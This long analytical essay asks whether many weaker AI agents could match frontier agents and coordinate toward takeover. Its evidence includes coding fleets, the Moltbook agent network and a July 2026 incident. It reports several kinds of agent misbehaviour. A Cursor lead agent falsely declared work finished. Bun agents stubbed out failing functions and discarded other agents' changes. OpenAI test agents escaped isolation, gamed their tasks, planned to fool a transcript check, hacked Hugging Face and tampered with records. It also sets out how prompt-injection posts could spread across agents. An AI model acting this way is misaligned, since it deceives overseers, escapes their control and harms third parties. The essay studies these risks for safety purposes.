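Suppose a weak agent costs one cent per attempt and succeeds 1% of the time, while a strong agent costs a dollar and succeeds half the time. If checking is free, a success costs an average of $1 from the weak agent and $2 from the strong one. If each check costs ten cents, a success costs $11 from the weak agent, because someone has to check about 100 answers to find a good one, and $2.20 from the strong agent, which needs only about two checks.

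By Li and Bye's figures, the chips that run one frontier agent can run 11 to 58 copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Assuming that attempts take equally long and checking takes no resources, the copies match the frontier agent's average number of successes when each succeeds 1/11 as often with 11 copies, or 1/58 as often with 58. They can easily exceed these rates on tasks within their reach.

Nobody seems to have tested this directly against a frontier model with equal spending on both sides. The nearest experiment compares open-weight models with each other. In *Diversity over Scale*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) had five models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, each from a different company, improve machine-learning programs for 22 data-science competitions. In each of 200 rounds, every model rewrote the best program so far, and an automatic scorer ran the five new versions. The best new version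 became the next starting point if it was an improvement. The models could also see each other's recent crashes.

| System | Share of the starting program's error removed | Cost per competition |
|---|---|---|
| Five small models together | 38.1% | $1.42 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, the best of the five alone | 27.6% | $0.41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.4% | $0.58 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 41.4% | $1.90 |

The group clearly beat Llama 3.3 70B, and typically needed only ten cents to match that model's final score. It came within 7.1% of the much larger Qwen model at three quarters of the cost. However, its lead over its own best member was not statistically significant. The group also wrote 1,000 programs per competition, while each model working alone wrote 200, so some of its gain may have come from extra tries rather than from the variety of models.

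A further test gives better evidence that a group can do what its members cannot. It used a hiring exercise published by Anthropic, in which the goal is to make a small program run faster on a simulated chip. None of the five small models sped it up by even 0.01% alone. Together they cut the running time by 11.1% when the only feedback was whether a version worked, and by 8.3% when they also saw where it had failed. The large Qwen model cut it by 30.5% in the first setting and not at all in the second. This is one task, so it proves little about how often such gains occur, but the argument about weak agents depends on results of this kind.

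Mixtures of weak and strong models can also save money. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), a model with 4 billion parameters proposed solutions to 181 mathematics problems and GPT-4o judged them. The pair did as well as GPT-4o alone and used 2.5 times fewer GPT-4o tokens. In *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026), a small model tries each software repair first and passes its failures to a large one. The small model solved 62% of the easy tasks, against 77% for the large model, and the combination used less computing time without losing accuracy. Both methods need a strong model where the weak one fails, so an operator who cannot get a strong model cannot use them.

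Using many copies of a model becomes cheaper over time. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, 500 attempts would cost as much in four and a half years as one attempt costs now. Frontier models will also have improved by then, which matters a great deal if the copies are competing with them, as attackers do with defenders.

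### Where numbers can replace ability

Adding copies helps most when a weak model succeeds occasionally, success is easy to check, and failures do no harm. Searching software for security flaws fits well, since an exploit either works or doesn't, and an attacker can try it on a private copy of the program. Speeding up code and searching for proofs that a proof checker can confirm are similar.

Having many copies of one model vote on an answer is a poor substitute for testing it. Nobody can check in time whether a plan will succeed or whether a person will keep a secret, and on such questions a million copies add little to the judgment of one. Large numbers also help less when each failure makes the next attempt harder. An agent that needs 500 tries to break into one company's network gives the company 499 failures to notice. A population that tries 500 companies once each avoids much of this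 problem, provided it doesn't matter which one it gets into.

It is hard to show that a model can never do a task. If a model fails 100 times out of 100, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a population that made 500 attempts would be almost certain to succeed at least once. A safety test that gives a model a few dozen attempts at a dangerous task can therefore miss an ability that many copies would have together.

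## Agent fleets that built large software projects

Software work can be readily checked more often than work in most fields, because a program either passes its tests or fails them. In 2026, three accounts described groups of agents that had worked on a single program for a week or more. The groups were much bigger than the three-agent teams in Google's controlled comparison.

In January 2026, Wilson Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* described how hundreds of agents at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had written a web browser from scratch. In February, *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini, reported that 16 agents had written a C compiler, a program that translates C code into processor instructions. In July, Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* explained how he had used about 50 automated workflows to translate the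 535,496 lines of Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. He chose Rust because its compiler rejects many of the memory errors that kept making Bun crash.

| | Cursor's browser | Anthropic's C compiler | Bun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Mainly GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Fable 5, before its release |
| Agents at once | Hundreds | 16 | About 64 at the peak |
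| Time | Close to a week | Two weeks | 11 days |
| Cost | Trillions of tokens, no price given | Just under $20,000 | About $165,000 |
| Size of the result | Over 1 million lines | 100,000 lines | Just over 1 million lines |

Lin told the programmer Simon Willison in an interview that the browser fleet peaked at about 2,000 agents. Lin writes in *Towards self-driving codebases* that most runs peaked at several hundred.

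The teams used models that were at the frontier at the time, so the three projects are mainly evidence of how to divide a very large job. Independent tests of the results matter because Cursor and Anthropic both sell coding agents, and Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025.

### How the agents divided the work

Carlini gave each agent its own copy of the code and used no orchestrator. The agents chose their own tasks, usually the next most obvious problem. An agent locked a task, such as work on *if* statements, by putting a text file named after it in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git, the program that combined their changes, forced one of them to choose another. When an agent finished, it merged its changes with the other agents' work and removed the lock, and a fresh session began.

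Cursor's first fleet also consisted of agents with equal status that used locks, but it failed. The agents tracked who was doing what in one shared file, which only one agent could lock at a time. They held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and 20 agents got through about as much work as two or three. Cursor then dropped the lock and rejected an agent's update if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This reduced the waiting, but the agents still made small, safe changes and avoided the hard parts, because none was responsible for the whole project. Carlini's locks probably worked better because each one covered a single task, so no agent had to wait for access to the whole list.

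Cursor next gave the agents different roles and needed several attempts to find an arrangement that worked. In one version, a single lead agent had to plan, hand out tasks, review code and merge it. It paused at random, started doing the work itself and announced that the project was finished when it wasn't. In the final design, a root planner breaks the goal into tasks and writes no code. It can hand part of the goal to a sub-planner, which can do the same. Each worker takes one task, does it on its own copy of the code and sends the planner a report with any concerns. Workers never talk to each other, so the fleet avoids the steep growth in reading that Li and colleagues found when every agent reads everything.

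Bun was easier to divide because it already consisted of 1,448 files that agents could translate separately. An ordinary program ran the 64 agents in sixteen groups of four. In each group, one agent wrote the code, two looked for errors in it, and one applied their corrections. The reviewers saw the new code but not the writer's reasoning, so that the reasoning would not lead them to accept mistakes.

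### Tests as the shared standard

The agents needed to communicate little because they could see from the failures what work remained. While Carlini's compiler was failing many tests, each agent worked on a different one. Once it passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to make it compile a different open-source program, such as the database SQLite.

Carlini writes that the test has to be "nearly perfect", because Claude will otherwise solve the wrong problem. He spent most of his effort on the tests and the feedback they gave. When new features began to break old ones late in the project, he added automatic checks to prevent this. He also kept the tests' output to a few lines, since an agent can only take in a limited amount of text at once, and added a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent's sample stayed the same from run to run, so the agent could tell when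 it had broken something. The samples differed between agents and together covered all the tests.

Sumner's agents took about two days to produce the first translation, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, and none of it worked. The Rust compiler eventually reported about 16,000 errors, which the workflow sorted by package and divided among the 64 agents to fix. The agents then used Bun's own test suite, which makes more than a million checks. The tests are in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript, so they could test the Rust program as well as the Zig one. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

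In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin describes a newer Cursor system that uses compile errors to notify agents of changes. An agent that thinks a central part of the program has to change may change it and leave a comment explaining why. Code that relied on the old version then fails to compile, and the agents responsible for that code find the comment and update their parts. The agents also maintain a short guide to surprises they have encountered, which every new agent receives. Lin compares this to the way ants and termites coordinate by altering their surroundings.

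### Where the fleets broke down

Carlini's agents got stuck on the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, because it was one giant task and not hundreds of separate ones. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so 16 agents were no better than one. Carlini got round this with a new test that compiled most of the kernel with GCC, an established C compiler, and a random selection of files with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the bug was not in those files, and if it failed, the agent could recompile some of them with GCC to narrow the search. The agents could then work on different bugs in different files. This method only worked because a correct compiler already existed to compare with.

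Cursor's agents also converged on the same errors when every change had to be error-free. A single typo could halt the whole fleet, as many agents left their own tasks to fix it and got in each other's way. Cursor fixed this by allowing a small, steady number of errors, and Lin suggests a final clean-up before release.

Sumner's agents at first shared one copy of the code. Within about two minutes, some were running Git commands that set aside or discarded unfinished changes, including those of other agents. He banned the commands and split the agents among four copies. Later, when he asked them to get every package to compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty ones. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and within a few hours the problem was gone.

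Methods that worked for one fleet did not always work for the next. During the browser project, Cursor removed an agent that combined everyone's changes, because hundreds of workers were queuing for it. But when Cursor's old system tried to rebuild SQLite using Grok 4.5, a frontier model, it made 68,000 changes in about two hours and ran into more than 70,000 conflicts between them. One file had been changed by 1,173 agents, and planners unaware of each other had created three separate packages for the same job. Cursor paused the run. Its new system has planners record their decisions in shared documents, splits files that grow too large and hands each conflict to a neutral agent. Using the same model, the new system had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours.

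In all of these cases, people noticed the problem and changed the procedure. Lin says the browser fleet needed no help during its week of work, but by then his team had redesigned the system several times and rewritten the instructions. Sumner spent about three hours with Claude working out how to translate Zig into Rust, tried the method on three files, and then watched the workflows for most of the 11 days. *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler*, a press report from February 2026, questions whether "autonomous" is the right word for Carlini's project, since a person built the tests and feedback that kept it on course. The three projects therefore give little support to the third step of the argument, that agents can coordinate without human design.

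### How good the software was

The browser was the weakest of the three products. Fortune (2026) reported that Cursor's chief executive said it "kind of works", and Lin later wrote that it fell far short of polished software. Lin had never meant anyone to use it. The browser was supposed to be built from scratch, but he found that the agents had used some existing libraries that they could have written themselves.

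Carlini's compiler could build a working version of Linux 6.9 for three kinds of processor, though on one it relied on GCC for part of the start-up code. Outside experts gave mixed verdicts. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026), who created the widely used LLVM and Clang compilers, compared Carlini's compiler to the early work of a strong undergraduate team. He saw nothing new in its design, and thought the agents had aimed at passing the tests and that the compiler would not handle code outside those tests well.

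John Regehr (2026), whose research group makes tools that generate random programs to test compilers, checked this. In an earlier trial, the compiler had silently mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from one of the tools and 5 of 101 from another. Regehr had OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex fix the bugs he found. After 11 fixes, he ran about 200,000 programs from each tool and found no more mistranslations. So the compiler was closer to correct than Lattner's view suggests, at least for the parts of C that the tools cover. But Regehr considered the bugs elementary, and wrote that for people who work on production compilers, the compiler "isn't even a useful prototype".

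Claude's compiler also produces very slow programs. In the benchmark *CCC vs GCC*, a SQLite test took 10.3 seconds with the database compiled by GCC without optimisation, and more than two hours with it compiled by Claude's compiler. The benchmark's Linux kernel build failed at the last stage, linking. Carlini had warned that the compiler's linker was still buggy, and used GCC's for his own demonstration.

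Bun is the only one of the three in wide use. The new version passed its full test suite on all six platforms with no test skipped or deleted. Sumner reports that it fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig version and runs 2% to 5% faster on his benchmarks. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and concluded that the new Bun was already running on millions of devices. Willison also noted that on 19 July it still had no official release outside Bun's test channel.

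Bun's developers also found 19 new bugs that the tests and the reviewing agents had missed, and have since fixed them. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, Zig always runs the code inside an *assert* check, whereas Rust's debugging version of the check drops that code from the finished program. A necessary step inside such a check stopped running, but only in the version that users received. The writing and reviewing agents were copies of one model, so they may well have shared the habit of treating the two checks as equivalent.

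### What happened with cheaper and older models

Carlini had given every Claude 4 model the same project. The earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real program. Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, produced one that could compile Linux. Carlini gives no scores for the earlier attempts and doesn't say whether those models worked in teams of the same size. Even so, the difference in results is large for such a small difference in ability. Running more copies of Opus 4.6 did not overcome its limits. It repeatedly failed to write the missing start-up code small enough to fit the space Linux allows, though Carlini tried hard to help.

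Cursor's SQLite experiment is a more careful comparison. Lin's team gave the agents the 835-page SQLite manual and withheld the source code, the tests and internet access. It ran the old and new systems with four combinations of models and graded the results with a test suite of millions of database queries that the agents did not know about.

| Planner | Workers | Cost with the new system |
|---|---|---|
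| Claude Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |

After four hours, the new system's four runs got 73% to 85% of the queries right, and all of them later reached 100%. The old system's runs, with the same models and the same time, got 11% to 77%. How well the agents were organised therefore mattered more than which of these models they used. The results somewhat overstate the agents' ability, because SQLite's source code is public and the models had probably seen it in training.

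The result was no worse when Cursor replaced expensive workers with its own cheap model, Composer 2.5. In the run planned by Opus 4.8, the workers cost $411 in total, and planning accounted for about two thirds of the run's cost. Lin concludes that a large task needs a frontier model at only a few points, such as the first division of the work and the main design decisions.

But Composer 2.5 is cheap without being clearly weak. It scores about as well on benchmarks as Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*. Its low price also doesn't explain the whole saving. The GPT-5.5 run used 14.7 billion tokens, 5.7 times as many as the 2.6 billion in the cheapest run, but cost only about 1.4 times as much per token. A fleet can waste a lot of money on work that leads nowhere, whatever its models cost.

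A newer model can also do worse in a system tuned for other models. Cursor wanted to include GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model went into runaway spirals that the team had no time to fix.

None of the runs used a weak planner, or workers as far behind the frontier as GPT-4.1 mini was in the MAKER experiment. So nobody has shown that a fleet of only weak agents could build software this large.

### What a fleet of weak agents would need

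An operator who can buy a little time on a frontier model may be able to use it as the planner for weaker workers. In the cheapest SQLite run, planning cost about $930. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, so an operator able to train such a model further could run similar workers on rented machines. The company that supplied the planner would see a series of ordinary design questions.

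An operator without that access must also use weak models for planning. A bad plan does more damage than a bad worker, because hundreds of agents carry it out. In an early version of Cursor's browser, agents given vague instructions spent a lot of effort on rarely used features, and the fleet settled on a design that could not grow into a full browser. Frontier models made those mistakes, and weaker ones would presumably make more.

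The number of agents was not the main constraint in any of the projects. Carlini could not make good use of sixteen agents on the Linux kernel until he found a way to split up the work, and Cursor's old fleet got less done than its new one despite making changes 70 times as fast. A million agents would need a million separate tasks, and a person or system would have to keep finding them.

Given the lag Epoch AI found between frontier and open-weight models, an open-weight model about as capable as Opus 4.6, at least on benchmarks, should have been available by the summer. Carlini's system is a short loop around a coding agent, and GCC and the compiler test suites are free to download, so people could soon repeat his project with sub-frontier agents. Reusing the method for a takeover would be harder, because there is no test suite for keeping control of rented servers while their owners try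 to shut them down.

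## Moltbook: a large open network of agents without a common task

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents modelled on the forum Reddit, on 28 January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote, and people are only supposed to watch. Within days the agents appeared to be founding a religion, inventing a private language and calling for the end of humanity, and Elon Musk spoke of the early stages of the singularity. Moltbook matters here because a very large number of agents could reach each other there without anyone giving them a common task, whereas people had given the software fleets a goal, a shared body of code and a set of tests.

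### How agents joined

Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, a free program that turns a language model into a personal assistant. The owner chose the model and could describe the agent's personality in a text file. To join Moltbook, the owner had the agent register for an access key, then confirmed ownership with a post on X. Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) describes OpenClaw's "heartbeat", in which the agent wakes every four hours or more, browses the site, decides whether to write anything and goes dormant again. Schlicht put the interval nearer to half an hour. The agents also worked as assistants and coders, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), so Moltbook was a sideline for them.

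Not all of these agents were weak. OpenClaw works with Claude, GPT, Gemini and other models, according to Afisha Daily's *Появилась соцсеть для ИИ-агентов*. *Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) names GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the most capable and most frequently used models behind OpenClaw agents, and both were at or near the frontier in early 2026. The exact mix on Moltbook is uncertain because each owner chose their agent's model.

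### Seventeen thousand owners

The site soon claimed 1.5 million registered agents. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes how Wiz's researchers then found an access key in the code that the site sent to every visitor's browser. The key let anyone read and change the entire database, which held 35,000 email addresses, 4,060 private conversations between agents, and login credentials for all 1.5 million agents. Some of the conversations contained working OpenAI credentials in plain text. An outsider could have posted as any agent, or rewritten posts that thousands of agents would read. Schlicht had said publicly that he wrote none of the site's code and had left it to AI.

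Wiz also counted about 17,000 owners, or one for every 88 agents. The site had no limit on registrations, and Gal Nagli of Wiz said he had registered 500,000 accounts with a single OpenClaw agent. If those accounts were still in the total, they made up a third of the population. The site also had no way to check whether an account was run by an AI, since a person could post directly with a simple script.

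Schlicht's team closed the holes within about three hours of Wiz's first message on 31 January. The site went offline for roughly 44 hours, and every agent needed new credentials to return. In February Moltbook added a puzzle that a language model can solve faster than a person, though a person can hand the puzzle to a model. Meta bought Moltbook in March, and the site is still running. In June Moltbook claimed 2.9 million registered agents, about 207,000 of them verified as belonging to a human owner.

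### Many comments, few conversations

*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covers the first three and a half days of activity, with 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments by 6,159 active agents. Nearly every post got a comment, and half of the first comments arrived within 24 seconds. But 93.5% of comments got no reply. When one agent replied to another, the chance that the second had ever replied to the first was about 20%, compared with 30% to 70% on some human networks. A third of all messages were exact copies of other messages, and seven templates, several of them advertising cryptocurrency, made up 16% of the total.

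Agents also created 4,532 communities in those few days, but only 486 ever received a post.

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) used a larger data set, with 290,251 posts and 1.84 million comments up to 8 February, to test whether agents influenced each other. The researchers converted each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that posts on similar subjects get similar numbers. They compared what an agent wrote before and after it commented on another agent's post. If that post had influenced the agent, the agent's later posts should have been more similar to it than the earlier ones. On average the similarity did not change, and the result looked the same for posts the agent had not commented on. Agents also didn't start writing more like their own popular posts.

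Li, Li and Zhou also looked for leaders. A different handful of agents stood out each day. To test for shared memory, the researchers published 45 posts asking which users or posts were worth knowing about. Thirty drew no comments, and only one drew recommendations that pointed to real accounts or posts.

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) reaches a more favorable conclusion from the largest sample, which covers over 4 million posts and 19 million comments by about 185,000 active agents. Activity was very unequal and attention to posts faded over time, much as in human communities. These similarities are real but show little about cooperation. Holtz notes that networks with no social life can have the same overall shape.

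### How much of it came from people

Ning Li used the heartbeat to estimate how many accounts were acting on their own. An agent that follows its schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, whereas a person will prompt it at irregular times. He divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by their average, and treated a result below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and one above 1 as a sign of human influence. His data covered 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from 55,932 agents over two weeks. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and the rest were unclear.

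The shutdown made a check possible, because owners had to reconnect their agents by hand afterward. Among the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Irregular timing therefore seems to correlate with an attentive owner. But it did not correlate with promotional content or with the kind of X account that owned the agent, and an agent might post irregularly because it often has nothing to post. The 54.8% is best treated as a rough estimate.

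The evidence on the famous posts is stronger. Ning Li traced six viral phenomena to the accounts that started them, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four of the originating accounts had suspicious timing or went quiet after the restart, the site's design had encouraged the fifth phenomenon, and the sixth was mixed. Li also cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who found that some widely shared screenshots came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist.

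Much of the volume was artificial too. Four accounts, posting less than a second apart, wrote 32% of all comments in Ning Li's data. After the site intervened, their share of activity fell to 0.5%.

### A direct test of joint ability

The observational studies could not show what the agents would do if given a problem. For the Superminds test, researchers put their own agents on Moltbook, disguised as ordinary members, and had them post three kinds of task. The researchers counted the result as collective intelligence only if the group did better than its best member would have done alone.

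| Task | Posts | Posts with no reply | What the replies achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard exam questions | 2,158 | 98.4% | At least one right answer to 4 questions |
| School arithmetic, with the facts scattered over several agents' comments | 103 | 90.3% | 11 right answers in 12 attempts |
| Counting on from the last number in the thread | 50 | 70% | 6 correct continuations in 17 replies |

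Working alone, GPT-5.2 got 7.0% of the exam questions right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 15.7%. On the 35 questions that drew any comment, Moltbook's agents found four right answers, GPT-5.2 five and Claude Sonnet 4.6 seven. Those differences are too small to mean much. Of the comments, 76.5% were superficial or irrelevant, typically praise or expressions of interest.

The lack of replies may be partly due to the test itself. In Li, Li and Zhou's data, 81% of ordinary posts had received comments, and in Holtz's almost 95% had. Agents may be much less likely to answer an exam question from an unknown account than a post about consciousness, and the site had since suppressed some of the accounts that commented on everything. The Superminds paper responds that threads were shallow all over the platform. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the test posts went unanswered so much more often than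 others. In a separate study, Yee and Sharma recorded a 6.7% success rate on cooperative tasks, according to *Governance by Design* (2026), which calls the evidence preliminary.

### Why the numbers added so little

The lack of a common goal explains most of this. The agents nearly always got the arithmetic right when they tried, but they had no reason to try, because their owners had set them up for other work and nothing on the site depended on the answer. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) recounts how groups of OpenAI agents that did have tasks to finish organised themselves twice in 2026, although OpenAI had given them no approved way to do so.

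A lack of lasting memory is a weaker explanation. The agents that wrote Carlini's compiler started every session afresh and still built on each other's work, because the code and test results recorded what had been done. Moltbook also kept a public record, but no agent had to consult it before writing. Ning Li found that in threads started by autonomous agents, the features of the opening post faded by half every 0.72 levels of reply. At that rate, only about 15% would be left two levels down. A group can't work through a problem in many steps under those conditions, though a single good reply would still be possible.

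Division of labour cannot be the main reason, because the agents also mostly ignored counting, which requires none. It would have mattered later if they had taken on a large task.

Votes were the only check on quality, and *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) reports that the top tenth of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes. Agents also didn't adapt to the votes. In the exam test, four threads contained a right answer but only three settled on it, which hints that threads with more participants would have passed over right answers more often. If a site had got its agents to work on a problem, it would soon have needed a way to verify their answers.

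### What spreads in such a network

A network that is useless for solving problems can still be good at spreading content. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* cites Manik and Wang's finding that 18.4% of posts contained language urging other agents to do something. Ning Li cites the Simula Research Laboratory's finding of prompt injections in 2.6% of content. A prompt injection is text written to make an AI that reads it follow the writer's instructions instead of its owner's.

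Useful habits may spread in the same way. Hindustan Times' *AI agents, Moltys, on Moltbook are reacting to humans* describes an agent that advised others to build something for their owners every night without being asked. Another replied that it was "stealing this" and that its human had just approved the routine. Li, Li and Zhou saw memecoins, cryptocurrencies based on jokes, spread through thousands of posts, which they consider a sign that agents can coordinate fast when posting is tied directly to a reward. Owners hoping to make money were probably behind some of those posts, since Ning Li found that cryptocurrency promotion came largely from accounts with signs of human prompting.

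Spreading an instruction takes much less cooperation than solving a problem. If 200 agents read each copy of a malicious post and 1% of them obey it by posting a copy of their own, each copy produces two more, and a single post leads to over 1,000 new copies in the tenth round. With a four-hour heartbeat, that would take less than two days, and no agent would need to hold a conversation. The correlated errors that make identical models poor at voting could also help an attacker, because a text that fools one copy of a model may fool many.

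The damage could go well beyond the site, because OpenClaw agents act on their owners' computers. Security specialists at 1Password and Cisco warned that OpenClaw's "skills", add-on instructions that agents can install, were not properly isolated, and that a malicious skill could run programs or steal data.

It is unclear how often agents on Moltbook obeyed such posts. The 2.6% figure is for attempts, successful or not, and Li, Li and Zhou's finding that agents barely influenced each other is based on what the agents wrote. An agent that quietly sent its owner's passwords to a stranger would look unchanged in their data. Some agents did push back. According to *MoltNet* (2026), Manik and Wang found that posts urging action were more likely than others to draw replies warning against unsafe behaviour.

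### The size of the population

The number of registered accounts is a very poor measure of the size of an agent population. By 8 February, 38,830 accounts had written a post and 18,285 had written a comment, so at most about 57,000 had done either. That is less than 4% of the 1.5 million accounts registered a week earlier.

Conversations also did not get deeper as the number of active agents grew. Holtz's sample had 6,159 agents and an average comment depth of 1.07, where 1 means a direct reply to the post. Ning Li's sample had nine times as many agents, and 93.8% of its comments were still direct replies. Like the earlier agents, the additional ones mostly looked at new posts, left a comment and moved on.

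Repeated sampling works without conversation between agents, but only if many of them attempt the same problem. On Moltbook almost none did, and usually no agent attempted a given exam question.

Moltbook is evidence against the idea that coordination will appear by itself once enough agents can reach each other. Many of its agents ran on frontier models, and weaker ones probably would not have cooperated more. Moltbook is not much evidence about populations whose members have a reason to work together, such as the markets of paid agents in Google DeepMind's patchwork hypothesis or 50,000 agents following a criminal's instructions.

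## The 1,200 OpenAI agents that coordinated in July 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing found a way to message each other, although each had its own task and OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Unlike the agents on Moltbook, they had a reason to cooperate, because many were stuck on tasks that nobody could solve. Within a few days they got around their isolation, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and tampered with the records of their own work.

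*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the agents organised themselves. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices with more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models and could remove confidential details from their text. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI's own technical report, published the same day, 26 August, goes back to May.

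### The task and the models

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent got a program with a known security flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Under the instructions, an agent would fail if it got the text any other way. But an estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, because the flaw gave no access to the text.

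From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of these agents, some with budgets that let them run for days. Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. Some of them searched an internal service that all the agents used to fetch software, and noticed traces of other agents at work there. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Ajeya Cotra said that the overwhelming majority of the agents that got in touch this way had impossible tasks.

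About 95% of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI calls its "highly-persistent internal model". The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the research model as highly capable and comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents were strong by the standards of the time, so the incident is evidence about the third and fourth steps of the argument, on coordination and on turning against human wishes, but not about the second.

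To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. Wijk and colleagues think the filters would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions. Someone who runs an open-weight model can leave such filters out.

### From one request for help to 1,200 agents

On the evening of 8 July, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 had been working for hours and had concluded that its task was impossible. It realised that it could leave short texts where other agents would see them, and posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and after six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. Other agents had set up a similar message board five hours earlier, but it never became as popular. The main board grew again when OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July.

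The 1,200 agents that eventually took part were a small minority of those OpenAI launched. OpenAI has not published the exact number, but if it was 20,000, 6% found the board.

Wijk and colleagues sorted the messages from 7 to 13 July by type:

| Type of message | Number |
|---|---|
| Information and ideas | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Files | 5,161 |
| Coordination, such as plans, claims and objections | 3,810 |
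| Automatic logs | 3,115 |

At least 24,778 messages, more than a third of those that were not files, were answers or acknowledgements that named their sender or intended recipient. Wijk and colleagues suspect the true number is much higher. Researchers measured replies differently on Moltbook, but the OpenAI agents clearly talked to each other far more than the agents there did.

One reason is that any trick that got one agent past an impossible task might work for the others. The agents also worked continuously, while those on Moltbook checked in only occasionally.

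Their similarity may also have helped. Wijk and colleagues often saw agents understand messages that seemed far too short to make sense, perhaps because the writer and reader were copies of the same or a similar model working on similar tasks. Because copies of one model think alike, they add little to a vote, but they may also find it unusually easy to work together.

### A coordinator and its assignments

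Within hours, the agents on the board had found a shortcut that gave them the right answer to any of their tasks. They did not simply submit the answers, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a second check would look through their transcripts and reject answers obtained by a shortcut. The group spent the next few days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI had not included.

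About ten hours after the first message, a new agent joined with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. It named itself PHASEONE[big] (the brackets mark a detail that OpenAI removed). PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes on the work so far. PHASEONE[big] then divided the problem into three broad approaches and began assigning work to other agents, reasoning that it should "not own everything".

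While it was active, PHASEONE[big] sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. Its share fell from close to 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July, as other coordinators became more active. The agents that took its assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had at some point received work from PHASEONE[big], directly or through other agents. With such a small sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 49%.

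No person designed this arrangement. Cursor's engineers had to redesign their fleet several times before settling on planners that hand out work to other agents. The OpenAI agents reached a similar but much looser system within a day. Even the most prominent coordinator gave out only a tenth of the assignments, and it reported that too many agents were doing the same work.

### Rules for sharing

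The agents shared tools, files and access to outside computers, and could easily damage them if several acted at once. To avoid this, they gave a resource an owner, which decided who could use it and when. An agent could also post HOLD to make others wait, or announce a plan and give the others time to post a VETO.

In one case, a file that a team depended on disappeared while its owner was not responding. Another agent on the team had a copy but hesitated to restore it, because only the owner was supposed to make changes. It looked up how long an agent had waited in a similar earlier case, announced a countdown and, when nobody objected, restored the file. The owner later returned, thanked the agent and agreed to leave the file alone.

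The rules did not always work well. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object and went ahead when none did. Another found that somebody had overwritten its team's work despite a HOLD, and could not tell whether this was careless or hostile.

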